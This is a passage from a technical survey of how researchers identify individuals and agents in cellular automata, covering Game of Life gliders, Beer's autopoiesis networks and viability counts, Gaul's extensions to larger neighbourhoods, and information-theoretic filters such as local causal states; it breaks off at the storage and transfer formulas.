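# Finding individuals and agents in cellular automata and artificial-life simulations

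## Simulated worlds and the problem of telling a thing from its surroundings

A cellular automaton is a simulated world made of a grid of cells. At every step, each cell updates its state by the same rule, based on its own state and those of its neighbours. The mathematician John von Neumann designed the first one, with 29 possible states per cell, to show that a machine could build a copy of itself. Later automata are much simpler. Researchers in artificial life, the field that studies lifelike processes in simulations and other artificial media, use them because a very short rule can produce shapes that viewers see as objects. In Conway's Game of Life, the best known cellular automaton, and in newer ones such as Lenia, whose space, time and states are continuous, these shapes appear to move, persist, collide and die.

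The rule that produces these objects refers only to cells, so since the 1980s researchers have looked for ways to find the objects by calculation instead of by eye. Given a full record of what every cell did, they try to determine which sets of cells make up one thing and which of those things remain the same thing over time. They also ask whether any of these things act, when one fixed rule determines every event.

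### One rule and a glider

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* defines a cellular automaton by four features. It has a lattice of identical cells, in one, two or more dimensions. Each cell is in one of a finite number of states at each step. A cell's next state depends only on the states in its local neighbourhood. A transition function turns those states into the cell's next state, usually for all cells at once.

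The Game of Life is played on a plane of square cells, each either live or dead, and a cell's neighbours are the eight cells around it. *The Game of Life, Part I* (Gardner, 1970) introduced the rule to the public as a solitaire game with counters. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, dies of overpopulation if it has four or more, and dies of isolation if it has one or none. A dead cell becomes live only if it has exactly three live neighbours. All births and deaths happen simultaneously.

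John Conway, who devised the game, and his collaborators found an arrangement of five live cells, called a glider, that travels across the grid. The frames below show it over four steps, with # for a live cell.

```
step 0    step 1    step 2    step 3    step 4
.#..      ....      ....      ....      ....
..#.      #.#.      ..#.      .#..      ..#.
###.      .##.      #.#.      ..##      ...#
....      .#..      .##.      .##.      .###
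```

In the first step the top cell has only one live neighbour and dies, and so does the left-hand cell of the row of three. The dead cell at the left end of the second row has three live neighbours and comes alive, as does the dead cell under the middle of the row of three. In every later step, too, three cells survive, two die and two come alive. After two steps the shape is the original's mirror image in a diagonal line, slightly shifted. After four steps it has its original form again, one cell down and one cell to the right.

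No cell stays alive through all four steps. The only cell live in both the first and last frames, the single live cell of the second row, dies in the third step and comes back in the fourth. This raises the question of what has moved. Runestone Academy's textbook chapter *Realism* first gives the sceptical answer that an automaton consists of cells, and "there is no such thing as a toad or a loaf" (two other named Life patterns). On this view, the case for gliders is even weaker, because they do not keep the same cells. The chapter then retracts most of this, noting that hurricanes are patterns of air flow and people's bodies do not keep the same cells either, yet we readily count both as real.

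The claim that a glider is present goes beyond the automaton's rule, so it needs a criterion. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) uses a crude one, which treats a box of cells as a separate object if the box contains something and the ring of cells just outside it is empty. This works for a lone glider, but it also accepts a larger box around two gliders as one object, and it no longer identifies a glider once the glider touches something else.

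The other extreme is to accept every pattern. In most of this literature, a pattern is a set of cells at given places and times, together with their values. A four-by-four grid followed for three steps has 48 place-and-time positions, and a pattern can fix each of them as live, fix it as dead or leave it open, which makes about 8 × 10²² patterns. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, calls the choice among them the problem of identity. His example of a bad candidate is half a glider together with half of a distant block (a stable square of four live cells). Almost everyone would reject this candidate, but it fits the definition of a pattern.

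### Entities, individuals and agents

Terms for what a method finds vary from author to author. An entity is a pattern, alive or not, that some method separates from its surroundings as one thing, such as a soap bubble. An individual is an entity that keeps its identity over time, usually through its own processes. An agent is an individual that also perceives, acts and pursues goals.

Biehl, Ikegami and Polani (2016), in *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*, take these requirements from the literature on agency and put individuality first, because a capacity to act has to belong to something. Many authors add that an agent's goals should be its own, such as its continued existence, rather than a programmer's. Because individuality comes first, the strategy is to find all persisting things, including rocks and crystals, and then identify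 the agents among them. Biehl repeatedly uses the resulting constraint that, if every agent is an entity, a definition of entity must allow whatever any agent is known to do. For example, if some agent is green, a definition on which all entities are blue is wrong.

Action is an awkward requirement in a cellular automaton, because the rule determines everything that happens and no pattern can add to it. *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (Biehl and Polani, 2017) gets around this by comparing possible runs. An entity acts at time t if there is another run in which a different entity occupies the same cells at t, everything outside those cells is identical, and the two entities differ at t + 1. Since the surroundings are the same in both runs, no observer located in them could predict which continuation will follow. To define perception, the paper holds an entity's past fixed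 and groups together the possible surroundings that lead to the same next state of the entity. Each group counts as one perception. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (Beer, 2014) had set out to do this kind of grouping exhaustively for the glider, starting from autopoiesis, the idea that a living system produces itself.

This definition of action is easy to satisfy. Biehl draws two gliders that occupy the same cells, counting the rim of dead cells around each, and differ only in the centre cell and the cell below it. Swapping the values of those two cells in the first frame above turns a glider heading down and right into one heading up and right. On an otherwise empty grid the two gliders satisfy every condition in the definition, so if gliders count as entities, each is acting at that step. Biehl and Polani do not require an action to have a purpose. They rely on a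 definition of goals, which they do not yet have, to exclude cases that nobody would call agency.

### What makes a living thing hard to follow

Biehl and colleagues imagine a simulation accurate enough to reproduce the whole biosphere, and they identify three obstacles to following one bacterium through it.

The first difficulty is metabolism. Suppose the simulation tracks particles, and we list every particle in the bacterium at some moment. Some time later, many of them are drifting in the water outside, and the bacterium contains others that were never on the list.

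Motility causes the same trouble in a simulation that tracks field values at fixed places. An observer who keeps watching the places that the bacterium occupied ends up watching water that it has left. Cellular automata are simulations of this kind, since each cell is a fixed place. After eight steps, a glider's live cells are all different from the ones it started with.

The third obstacle, counterfactual variation, appears only when one compares runs. If the simulation starts slightly differently, an organism may appear elsewhere or not at all, or it may meet different circumstances and go left instead of right. The cells that belong to it at a given time in one run may not belong to any organism at that time in another.

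This last obstacle is the most serious one for formal definitions. A natural way to define an individual is as a list of cells that can change at each time step, which allows for metabolism and motility. But the list is the same in every run, whereas a glider can appear at different places and times in different runs. Biehl and colleagues raise this objection to the proposal of Krakauer and colleagues (2014), whose measures average over all the states that the cells can take and so divide individual from environment in the same way for every run. The objection does not apply to patterns, because a pattern also specifies the values of its cells and therefore occurs in some runs but not others.

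The three obstacles are good tests for any method, but they have limits. Biehl notes that he has not dealt with birth, death, growth and replication, which a definition of entity should also allow. The claim that organisms vary between possible histories of the biosphere is also an assumption, as Biehl and colleagues say, because the biosphere, unlike a simulation, cannot be rerun.

### Bits, and where the probabilities come from

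Most of the methods use information theory to measure how much information one part of a world provides about another. The entropy of a variable X, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z), is the same reduction when Z is already known.

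The *Stanford Encyclopedia* introduces cellular automata with a row of pupils. A pupil wears a hat in the next class if exactly one of her two neighbours wears one now. L and R are the current states of her left and right neighbours, and N is her own next state. Suppose a fair coin decides L, and R is independent of L, with the probability that the right neighbour wears a hat varying from case to case.

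| Chance that R wears a hat | I(L;N) | I(L;N given R) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 1/4 | 0.19 bits | 1 bit |
| 1/2 | 0 bits | 1 bit |

If the right neighbour never wears a hat, N always equals L, so L alone determines N. If the right neighbour wears one with probability one quarter, someone who knows L can guess N correctly three times in four. The remaining uncertainty is 0.81 bits out of one, so L provides 0.19 bits of information about N. At probability one half, L alone provides no information about N. In all three cases, someone who knows both L and R can work out N exactly. A method that looks only at pairs of cells would miss the connection in the last row, though it is as strong there as in the other two.

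The rule stayed the same, and only the mix of starting states changed. In any single run of a deterministic world, each cell's behavior is certain, so every entropy is zero. To get probabilities, a researcher has to choose an ensemble, which is a set of runs with a weight for each. In a deterministic world, that means choosing how likely each starting state is.

Biehl and colleagues ran the Game of Life on a four-by-four grid whose edges wrap around, and gave all 65,536 possible starting grids equal weight. The probability of a pattern is then the share of starting grids whose runs contain it. They looked only at steps 8, 9 and 10, which leaves out many short-lived patterns. Exhaustive counting quickly becomes infeasible as the grid grows, because a ten-by-ten grid has about 10³⁰ states.

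Weighting all starting grids equally affects which patterns count as cohesive. At step 0 of such an ensemble, every cell is an independent coin toss, so the five live cells of a glider in the first frame carry no information about one another. Statistical cohesion appears only after the rule has run for a while. If every run instead begins with a single glider at a random place on an empty grid, its cells are correlated from the start because the researcher put them there together. Any judgment that a pattern is an entity is therefore relative to an ensemble when it rests on statistical measures like these.

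### Watching and intervening

Even with the ensemble settled, information measured by observation alone can suggest that one thing influences another when it doesn't. In the Game of Life, a blinker is a row of three live cells that flips between horizontal and vertical at every step. If one coin toss decides whether two distant blinkers both start horizontal or both start vertical, seeing one reveals the state of the other, so their mutual information is one bit at every step. But if an end cell is removed from one blinker, its two remaining cells have one live neighbour each and die at the next step, while the other blinker keeps flipping as before. The shared bit comes from the coin toss, not from any influence between the blinkers.

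Removing that cell is an intervention. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, defines an intervention in a cellular automaton as replacing the configuration at some time with a modified one and running the rule on from there. Comparing the altered run with the original shows exactly which later cells depended on the change. In the Game of Life, the effect can spread by at most one cell per step in any direction, which limits where one has to look. Interventions can also create configurations that the rule could never produce, since some configurations of the Game of Life have no predecessor and can occur only at the start of a run or through an intervention.

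Doubrovinski's intervention test can't distinguish a glider from empty space. It checks whether one region passes its changes on to a later one by overwriting the first region with most of its possible contents, so the result doesn't depend on what was there originally. Observation alone can mistake empty space for an object. He shows that if the starting object is simple enough, a small window moving through empty space passes a test of continuity, because its contents at each step follow easily from those at the step before. Only an intervention shows that the window is empty. Doubrovinski proves that neither kind of evidence is enough alone, because two systems can have identical runs, and even the same record of which cells depend on which, and still contain different individuals.

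## The glider as a self-producing network of processes

A living cell makes its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. Its boundary therefore does not depend on where an observer draws a line. In 1974 Francisco Varela, Humberto Maturana and Ricardo Uribe based a definition of living systems on this observation and presented it with a test and a computer simulation. They called the property autopoiesis, from the Greek words for "self" and "production".

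In *Biological Organisation and Viability*, an undergraduate thesis from Indiana University, Gaul (2025) reduces their long definition to two conditions. A network of processes must keep regenerating itself through the components it produces, and it must produce and maintain a spatial boundary on which it depends. The definition leaves out reproduction and evolution because a thing has to exist as a unit before anything can copy it. It also separates a system's organisation, the relations among processes that make it the kind of thing it is, from its structure, the components that realise those relations at a given moment. We can therefore follow a bacterium as the same individual while it replaces its molecules and swims elsewhere.

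### A simulated cell and a six-point test

The 1974 simulation runs a simple chemistry on a square grid, where particles of substrate, links and a catalyst move at random. The catalyst turns two substrate particles into one link. Each link can bond to at most two others, so links form chains. A link can also decay back into two substrate particles. Substrate passes through a chain, but links and catalysts do not. If a chain closes into a ring around the catalyst, the catalyst keeps making links from the substrate that seeps in, and the ring traps those links inside. When a link in the ring decays, a free link can drift into the gap and bond there, which repairs the membrane.

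The test consists of six questions, to be asked in order of any candidate.

1. Can an observer identify the candidate's boundaries by interacting with it? If not, there is nothing to describe.
2. Does it have components that the observer can describe?
3. Is it a mechanism, in the sense that the properties of the components determine how they interact and change?
4. Do the boundary components hold together as a boundary through their own interactions? If not, the observer has drawn the boundary.
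5. Do interactions among the candidate's components produce the boundary components?
6. Do they produce the other components too? The test exempts a component that nothing in the system produces only if it is a permanent and necessary part of the production of others. A component that contributes to no production counts against the candidate.

Nothing in the simulation produces the catalyst, so it passes only because of the exemption in the sixth question. The fourth question is the most useful for finding individuals because it rules out arbitrary outlines. But the first question requires a candidate with a recognisable edge, so somebody has to propose one before the test can start.

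The simulation also depended on a reaction that its published description left out. Barry McMullin and Varela found the omission when they returned to the simulation in 1997, after it had been the standard example of a self-repairing individual for 23 years. In the original program, a free link next to an intact stretch of chain could not form bonds. Without that rule, free links inside the ring bond to one another and are no longer available to repair a gap, so the membrane fails.

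### A chemistry of live and dead cells

The cognitive scientist Randall Beer proposed a smaller model in *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004). Particles in the 1974 simulation move at random, so a researcher can only run it repeatedly and watch. In the Game of Life, a researcher can compute every consequence of a configuration, and Beer has spent two decades doing this for the glider.

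Beer treats the update rule as a physics and derives a chemistry from it, with live and dead cells as the two kinds of molecule. A process is a reaction whose reactants are a cell and its eight neighbours and whose product is the central cell's next state. A three-by-three block can be filled in 512 ways, so there are 512 processes, which he sorts into four classes by what happens to the central cell. A dead cell comes alive in 56 of them (production), a live cell dies in 172 (destruction), a live cell stays alive in 84 (1-maintenance), and a dead cell stays dead in 200 (0-maintenance). One process enables another when its product is one of the other's nine reactants at the next step.

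Beer defines the glider as its five live cells plus every dead cell that touches one of them. He includes the dead cells because the live cells behave as they do only because the cells around them are dead. The dead cells also act as a membrane, since any outside influence has to pass through them to reach the live cells. By this definition, the glider has 22 cells in the first frame of its cycle. Below, # marks a live cell, o a dead cell that belongs to the glider, and ? a cell outside it.

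```
?ooo?
?o#oo
ooo#o
o###o
ooooo
```

The glider alone determines the next states of its five live cells, because all their neighbours lie inside it. Three survive and two die. The dead cell in the middle has five live neighbours and stays dead. The other 16 dead cells each have at least one neighbour outside the glider, so their next states can depend on the surroundings. For these 16 cells, Beer introduced partial processes, in which some of the nine reactants are unknown. A partial process stands for all the complete processes that agree with it on the known cells.

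Beer first traced the network for a glider on an empty grid, recording which product enabled which process until the network closed on itself. He then added partial processes along the edge and traced the effects of different surroundings. *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, 2024) contains the first published version of the whole network. The network covers 16 glider configurations, because a glider has two basic shapes, which Beer calls the wedge and the rocket, each with eight rotations and reflections. It has 352 processes and 5,912 links between them.

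| Process | Per configuration | All 16 configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Live cell survives | 3 | 48 |
| Live cell dies | 2 | 32 |
| Dead cell stays dead | 1 | 16 |
| Dead cell at the edge, partial process | 16 | 256 |
| Total | 22 | 352 |

The network contains no complete production process, although two cells come alive at every step of a glider's movement. Both births happen at the edge and depend on the surrounding cells, so a glider can produce itself only when those cells are in suitable states. In the diagram, the second cell of the middle row has three live neighbours and is about to come alive. It also neighbours the outside cell at the start of the row above. If that outside cell were live, the cell in the middle row would have four live neighbours and stay dead.

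Thirty-two of the processes, two per configuration, enable no other process in the network. Beer and colleagues describe them as waste that the glider sheds as it moves, and exclude them from the closed part of the network, which has 320 processes and 5,608 links by Gaul's count. On a strict reading of the sixth question of the 1974 test, these cells would count against the glider because they contribute to no production. Beer's version of autopoiesis is a little more lenient.

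### From the network back to a shape

The network records which processes enable which, but not where they occur. Beer and colleagues nevertheless recover the glider's shape from it. If one process supplies the left-hand reactant of another, the second process must be one cell to the right of the first. For each process, their algorithm sorts all the processes enabled by that process into groups that fit together around a single product. It then merges any two groups that share a process, until no more can be merged. This leaves 16 separate arrangements of 22 processes, which are the 16 glider configurations. The method works even if the waste processes are deleted first, because the neighbouring processes imply where they belong.

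This checks that the network contains everything needed to specify a glider. The result is not very surprising, because each link records the product's position among the nine reactants, so the links together store the geometry. The method can fail, though. Gaul found that for one version of the blinker's network, the shapes lack part of their boundary, and he has to add the missing dead cells afterwards.

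### What a glider survives

Beer's interaction graph replaces each arrangement of processes with the configuration it describes, and each bundle of links between arrangements with a single arrow. The graph has 16 nodes and 48 arrows, and each arrow stands for a set of surroundings that turns one glider configuration into another. Maturana and Varela define a system's cognitive domain as the set of interactions it can undergo without losing its organisation, so on their account every living thing is cognitive, with or without a nervous system. Gaul remarks that readers who find this use of "cognitive" too broad can reject the word and still accept the idea.

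Beer had already obtained the same graph by brute force in 2014. The 24 cells directly surrounding a glider's 22 cells can form 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 combinations of live and dead cells. He tried every combination on one wedge and one rocket, with the rest of the grid empty, and grouped the ones the glider survived by the configuration that followed. This gave six classes, which he named after colours.

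| Class | Shape before | Surroundings in the class | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Wedge | 8,320 | Rocket, as in empty space |
| Blue | Wedge | 21,112 | Wedge, same heading |
| Brown | Wedge | 8,192 | Rocket, heading reversed |
| Orange | Wedge | 34,816 | Rocket, heading reversed |
| Gray | Rocket | 15,456 | Wedge, as in empty space |
| Green | Rocket | 7,040 | Rocket, heading turned by a right angle |

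All other surroundings, 99.57 percent of the total for the wedge and 99.87 percent for the rocket, destroy the glider. The single outside cell described above, which can block a birth, strongly affects the outcome. The black and blue classes require it to be dead and the brown and orange classes require it to be live, so a wedge that survives a blocked birth always turns round.

The wedge survives one step in 72,440 different surroundings. If the grid then runs on undisturbed, it survives a second step in only 4,458 of these and more than ten steps in 2,241. Beer found that when two gliders meet on an otherwise empty grid, either at least one is destroyed or neither changes the other's course, because a glider changes course only when there are live cells in at least two separate places around it. For sufficiently small grids, *Bittorio revisited* (Beer, 2019) worked out how a glider responds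 to its surroundings and how they respond to it, and derived every possible life history of a glider there.

*Resilient Life* (2020) tested a large number of self-maintaining patterns in the Game of Life by perturbing them. Few were resilient, although some structural features improved resilience.

The 2024 work goes one ring further out. As a glider moves, it takes over cells that used to be outside it, and what those cells become depends on the cells beyond them. Beer and colleagues therefore consider neighbourhoods of 78 cells, made up of the glider's 22, the 24 around them, and 32 more around those. About one in 2.1 million of the 2⁷⁸ ways to fill such a neighbourhood has a glider at its centre. These fillings form the glider's viability region, and they fall into two groups:

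- 183,360,743,800,832 fillings still have a glider after the next step;
- 143,876,619,822,432,256 fillings destroy it at the next step.

Beer and colleagues call this division the glider's intrinsic viability constraint. It follows from the glider's network and the rule, whereas most simulations of life impose such a constraint from outside. For instance, the programmer may declare a model cell dead once some concentration falls too low.

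The survivors are 0.127 percent of the total, or about 1 in 790. This share weights every filling equally, so each of the 56 outside cells has an even chance of being live, and 28 are live on average. If only the inner ring is random and everything beyond it is empty, Beer's 2014 counts give about 1 in 350, averaged over the two shapes. Both figures describe a glider placed among dense random cells, and the Game of Life rarely stays that dense for long.

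The outer ring also matters to whether a glider could count as an agent. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a theorist of embodied cognition, has argued that autopoiesis alone provides only the difference between existing and not existing. On his view, an organism must also regulate itself to stay away from the limits of its viability. Beer and colleagues point out that a glider cannot detect those limits, because whether it survives a step can depend on cells in the outer ring that cannot yet have influenced it. Gaul adds that the constraint already covers everything a glider can do, so the glider has no spare behaviour for avoiding destruction.

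### Gliders in random worlds

In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, Beer studied how gliders fare in surroundings that the Game of Life's own rule produces. He ran the game on 100-by-100 grids whose edges wrap around, where each cell started live with probability p. He tested values across the whole range of p, using 10,000 random starts for each.

Some gliders occur by chance in the random initial grid. A glider has 16 configurations, each with 5 live and 17 dead cells, so if each cell is live with probability p, the expected density is 16p⁵(1 − p)¹⁷ per grid position. This is greatest at p = 5/22, at about 1.2 gliders per 10,000 positions. Almost all of these initial gliders die at the first step, and nearly all the gliders present after it have formed from other debris.

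For initial densities p between 0.2 and 0.6, the number of gliders peaks at around step 60 and then declines slowly towards zero. Gliders form and are destroyed at almost the same rate throughout, with slightly more forming during the rise and slightly more being destroyed during the fall. They last indefinitely only in two narrow bands of p, close to the lower and upper densities beyond which a random start dies out completely. Beer attributes this to gliders forming only where activity is moderate and surviving only where there is little.

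In the same runs, the share of live cells settles at about 0.029 for a wide range of starts. If each of the 56 cells around a glider were live with that probability, independently of the others, 19 percent of gliders would have completely empty surroundings and would be safe for the next step. The survival rate would be higher still, since a glider also survives many surroundings that are not empty. The independence assumption is crude because debris in the Game of Life comes in clumps, but the gap between 1 in 790 (0.13 percent) and at least 19 percent shows how much the survival rate depends on the choice of ensemble.

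In 2023 Beer and Di Paolo used the glider to separate three kinds of fragility that the literature tends to group together as "precariousness". A system is systemically precarious if it can fall apart while its material persists. It is precarious in its processes if each of them would stop without support from the others. It is thermodynamically precarious if it needs a constant supply of energy or matter to avoid running down. A glider can fall apart, and a live cell on its own dies at the next step. But unlike any organism, a glider in empty space persists indefinitely without any supply of energy or matter. As a first step towards a more demanding physics, Beer had already experimented with forcing particular cells to stay live or dead. He found new patterns that depend on the forced cell, including a block that follows such a cell as it moves diagonally.

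### Larger neighbourhoods and continuous space

Beer's analysis relies on the Game of Life's neighbourhoods being small enough for a researcher to list every case. Gaul's *Autopoiesis in RealLife Euclidean Automata* began to extend the analysis in 2024, and his thesis gives the full version. The thesis makes the definitions explicit, but it is not independent confirmation of Beer's approach, because Beer supervised it.

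Larger than Life, a family of automata that Kellie Evans studied, generalises the Game of Life to larger neighbourhoods. A cell's next state depends on the share of live cells, itself included, in the square block of side 2r + 1 centred on it. A dead cell comes alive if that share lies within a birth interval, and a live cell survives if the share lies within a survival interval. The Game of Life is the case r = 1, with births at exactly 3/9 and survival from 3/9 to 4/9. At r = 5 a block has 121 cells, and one well-studied rule requires 34 to 45 live cells for birth and 34 to 58 for survival. Like the Game of Life, this rule has blocks, blinkers and moving patterns, known as bugs, some of which have a hollow of dead cells inside.

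Gaul defines a process as a set of positions in the neighbourhood together with their states. A partial process leaves some positions out. An individual's organisation is a directed graph whose nodes are processes. Each link records the product's state, its position in the next process, and the state of the cell it came from.

| Pattern | r | Processes | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 1 | 16 | 100 |
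| Blinker | 1 | 30 | 306 |
| Glider | 1 | 352 | 5,912 |
| Block | 3 | 100 | 3,364 |
| Blinker | 5 | 510 | 116,910 |
| Bug with a four-step cycle | 5 | 1,539 | 137,323 |

The smallest of these networks can be checked by hand. A block in the Game of Life is a square of four live cells inside a ring of 12 dead ones, so it has 16 processes on a four-by-four square. Each process enables itself and the processes on adjacent cells of the square, including diagonal ones. Along one dimension, 10 ordered pairs of positions are the same or adjacent, so in two dimensions there are 10 × 10 = 100 links.

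Unlike the glider, the bug does not respond to its surroundings in varied ways. Gaul's bug has four shapes, and from each one it either moves on to the next shape, as it would in empty space, or is destroyed by its surroundings. Nothing outside the bug can change the dead cells deep inside it in a single step. Gaul attributes part of this rigidity to his decision to admit only the shapes that occur in empty space. Admitting more shapes would require sequences in which the inside changes over two or more steps.

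Marcus Pivato's RealLife is the limit of Larger than Life as the neighbourhood radius r grows to infinity. It keeps the two states and separate time steps but replaces the grid with a continuous plane. Because an individual then has infinitely many processes, Gaul represents its organisation by a graphon, a function that records how every pair of points in a continuum is linked and serves as the limit of ever larger graphs. The case for convergence is strongest for blocks and blinkers, because Evans proved that they exist at every neighbourhood size. For hollow bugs, the evidence so far comes from simulation. The extension does not cover Lenia, where states and time are also continuous. Beer and colleagues had listed Lenia among the cases where they did not yet know what should replace the network.

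Gaul can also work backwards from an individual to the rules under which it could exist. For the block at r = 1, he finds that any rule works if births need a live share above 2/9 and the survival interval includes 4/9. Under these rules the block is guaranteed to persist in empty surroundings, though the method misses some others that would also work.

### Finding individuals or describing them

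Biehl objects that Beer's work starts with the glider and works out what follows from its being an entity, without providing a general criterion for what counts as one. Beer's procedure supports this objection. In 2014 he defined a glider as a non-empty three-by-three pattern that reappears after four steps, one cell along in both directions. He checked all 512 three-by-three patterns by computer and found 16 that qualify, but the period and shift in the definition come from prior knowledge of how gliders move. In his study of random worlds, he counts each occurrence of one of these 16 patterns as a glider. He treats a glider as the same one from a step earlier if it lies entirely within the region that the earlier glider could have influenced. That rule needs a supplement when one glider splits into two, as Beer has observed, because both offspring may lie within the region.

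Gaul's definitions partly provide a general criterion because they apply to any pattern in a two-state world. An individual's live cells must have a border of dead cells as wide as the neighbourhood radius. Its possible shapes must form a closed set, in which each shape leads to another and follows from another, each in at least one environment. Every cell of the next shape must lie within one neighbourhood radius of some cell of the preceding shape. The surroundings may still produce some of those cells, as they do when a glider moves. Biehl's example of a bad candidate, half a glider together with half a distant block, fails the first condition because the cut leaves live cells where the border should be dead.

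Other cases are less clear. Two blocks with a single column of dead cells between them are stable in the Game of Life. Each block satisfies Gaul's conditions with the other as part of its surroundings, and the pair satisfies them as a single pattern with its own border. A rule that an individual's live cells must form one connected group would exclude the pair. But the toad, a common six-cell oscillator, alternates between one connected group and two, so the same rule would count it as one individual at one step and two at the next.

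The choice of shapes causes a similar difficulty. In empty space a glider takes only four shapes, and Gaul notes that these form a closed network, a quarter of the full one. Under the small network, a glider dies when debris turns it onto another heading and a new one appears in its place, whereas under the full network it is the same glider throughout. The choice reclassifies more than half of the survivable cases in Beer's 2014 counts, since 50,048 of the 94,936 involve a change of heading. Gaul writes that the choice of configurations is "to a certain extent, arbitrary", and leaves it to the community of observers. Beer and colleagues treat any disruption of the network as death, but acknowledge that counting a glider as alive if it re-forms immediately afterwards would move the boundary of its viability region.

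Gaul describes a way to search for individuals without picking them out first, by generating networks of processes at random and keeping those that are autopoietic. He dismisses it as impractical, and derives the networks in his thesis from patterns that people had already found. The search would also depend on his definition of a border, which assumes that a dead cell means empty space. In some automata, the background is a repeating pattern of live and dead cells, and the moving objects are disturbances in that pattern. These objects have no ring of dead cells around them, and Gaul says that allowing live cells in the border would require different mathematics.

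## Filters that highlight gliders by how they store and move information

Researchers use filters to find moving objects in automata with a patterned background, where Gaul's definition of a border fails. A filter scores every cell at every step so that whatever interrupts the ordinary background stands out. Each of Peter Grassberger's filters from the 1980s suited only one automaton, because he had to know the background before he could remove it. Later filters estimate what is ordinary from the run itself.

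### A glider made of background

The usual test cases are the elementary cellular automata. Their cells form a row, and each cell is live or dead. A cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, numbered from 0 to 255. Under rule 54, a dead cell comes alive if at least one neighbour is live, and a live cell survives only if both neighbours are dead. Each line below shows the same stretch of cells one step after the line above it.

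```
step 0   .###.###...#...#...#...#
step 1   #...#...#.###.###.###.##
step 2   ##.###.###...#...#...#..
step 3   ..#...#...#.###.###.###.
step 4   .###.###.###...#...#...#
```

On the right, the pattern repeats every four cells along the row and every four steps down each column. The left side has the same pattern, out of phase, and the seam between the two sides moves one cell to the right at every step. Researchers call the regular background a domain and a moving interruption a particle. A glider is a particle that repeats its shape as it travels, and a blinker is a repeating structure that stays in place.

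The seam shows only as a break in the repeating pattern of each column it crosses, and each row on its own looks normal. Cells in the tenth column should be dead for two steps and then live for two, but the cell at step 3 is dead one step too early because its left-hand neighbour was live at step 2. In the undisturbed pattern, that neighbour would have been dead. The filters differ in how they turn such a break into a number.

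### Grouping pasts that predict the same future

*Automatic Filters for the Detection of Coherent Structure in Spatiotemporal Systems* (Shalizi, Haslinger and colleagues, 2005) starts from the fact that influence travels at a limited speed. The past light cone of a cell at a given step contains every earlier cell that could have affected it. In an elementary automaton, that means three cells one step back, five two steps back, seven three steps back, and so on. The future light cone contains every cell it could affect.

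Two fillings of the past light cone are equivalent if they give every filling of the future light cone the same probability. A set of equivalent pasts is a local causal state:

```
state(past) = all pasts q for which P(future | q) = P(future | past)
```

Although the automaton is deterministic, a cell's past light cone does not fully determine its future light cone, because cells outside the past cone also affect the future cone. The causal states keep all of the past cone's predictive power, and no other summary that does so carries less information. Knowing the causal state at every point in a region also lets one predict the future of the whole region as well as its full past allows.

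The filter's score, the local statistical complexity, is −log₂ of the probability of the state that a cell is in. A state that covers half of all points scores 1 bit, and a state that covers one point in a thousand scores about 10 bits. Background states are common and score low, while states along a glider are rare and score high. A uniform field and a field of independent coin tosses both score zero, because every past in them gives the same prediction of the future.

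To estimate the states, Shalizi and colleagues limit both cones to a depth of three steps and list every past that occurs, in random order. They compare the futures that followed each past with those of the groups formed so far, using a chi-squared test at the 5 percent level. The past joins the first group whose futures do not differ significantly from its own, or starts a new group if there is none. The procedure does not use the automaton's rule. It converges on the true states as the data grow, although with limited data the order of the list affects the grouping. A depth of two was often enough, but rule 41 needed past cones five steps deep.

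The same procedure made gliders stand out in rules 110 and 54, whose backgrounds and gliders are completely different. In rule 54, most collisions scored highest. The procedure also picked out particles in rule 54 that are only phase shifts in the background and are hard to see by eye. Earlier researchers had found these with a filter built by hand for that one rule. Rules 22 and 146 both look like noise, but the filter showed walls between domains in rule 146 and no such structure in rule 22.

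*Automatic Filters* does not define domains in terms of causal states. *Local Causal States and Discrete Coherent Structures* (2018) does, using symmetry. It labels each cell with its causal state and defines a domain as a region where the labels repeat under certain shifts in space and time. For instance, the background of rule 54 repeats when shifted by two time steps and two cells. The paper compares these domains with those of an older method based on formal languages, which works directly from the rule. For every domain known from the older method, the paper runs the automaton from a row in that domain and computes the labels. In each case, the labels had the same spatial period, temporal period and recurrence time as the known domain. This match is empirical, not a proof, but it indicates that causal states capture features of the rule without access to it. The older method defines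 a particle as the boundary between two domains, which fits the seam in the diagram.

### Disturbing the cells instead of watching them

Shalizi and colleagues also built a filter that intervenes on the automaton, whereas causal states come from observation alone. It replaces a small patch of cells with each possible configuration in turn, runs the automaton for a fixed number of steps, and counts how many later cells differ from the original run. The weighted average of these differences, between 0 and 1, is the local sensitivity of that point. The researchers call the most sensitive structures "autonomous", meaning that the structures drive what happens around them.

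In rule 110, the gliders are sensitive but the background is not, because a fault in the background soon disappears or stays confined. In rule 146, the walls have high complexity but low sensitivity. The disordered domains on either side determine how a wall moves, so changing the wall itself has little effect.

The two scores were almost uncorrelated in rule 110, at 0.014. Shalizi and colleagues found a similar correlation, −0.006, in a two-dimensional automaton with four colours arranged in a cycle, where a cell takes the next colour when at least two of its eight neighbours have it. This rule fills the grid with rotating spirals. Sensitivity is highest in the spiral cores, then the domains, then the walls between spirals, while complexity is highest in the walls, then the cores, then the domains. Both filters find the structure that people see in the picture, but they rank its parts differently,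 so a high score alone doesn't show which part is the object. The sensitivity filter also takes a lot of computation, because a patch of nine cells in four colours has 262,143 alternative fillings to try at every point.

### Storage and transfer

A single score cannot show whether a structure stays put or travels, or in which direction. *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation* (Lizier, Prokopenko and Zomaya, 2008) uses separate scores for the information a cell's own history provides about its next state and the information each neighbour adds.

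```
storage  = log₂ [ p(next | own last k states) / p(next) ]

transfer = log₂ [ p(next | own last k states, neighbour's state)
                  / p(next | own last k states) ]
```

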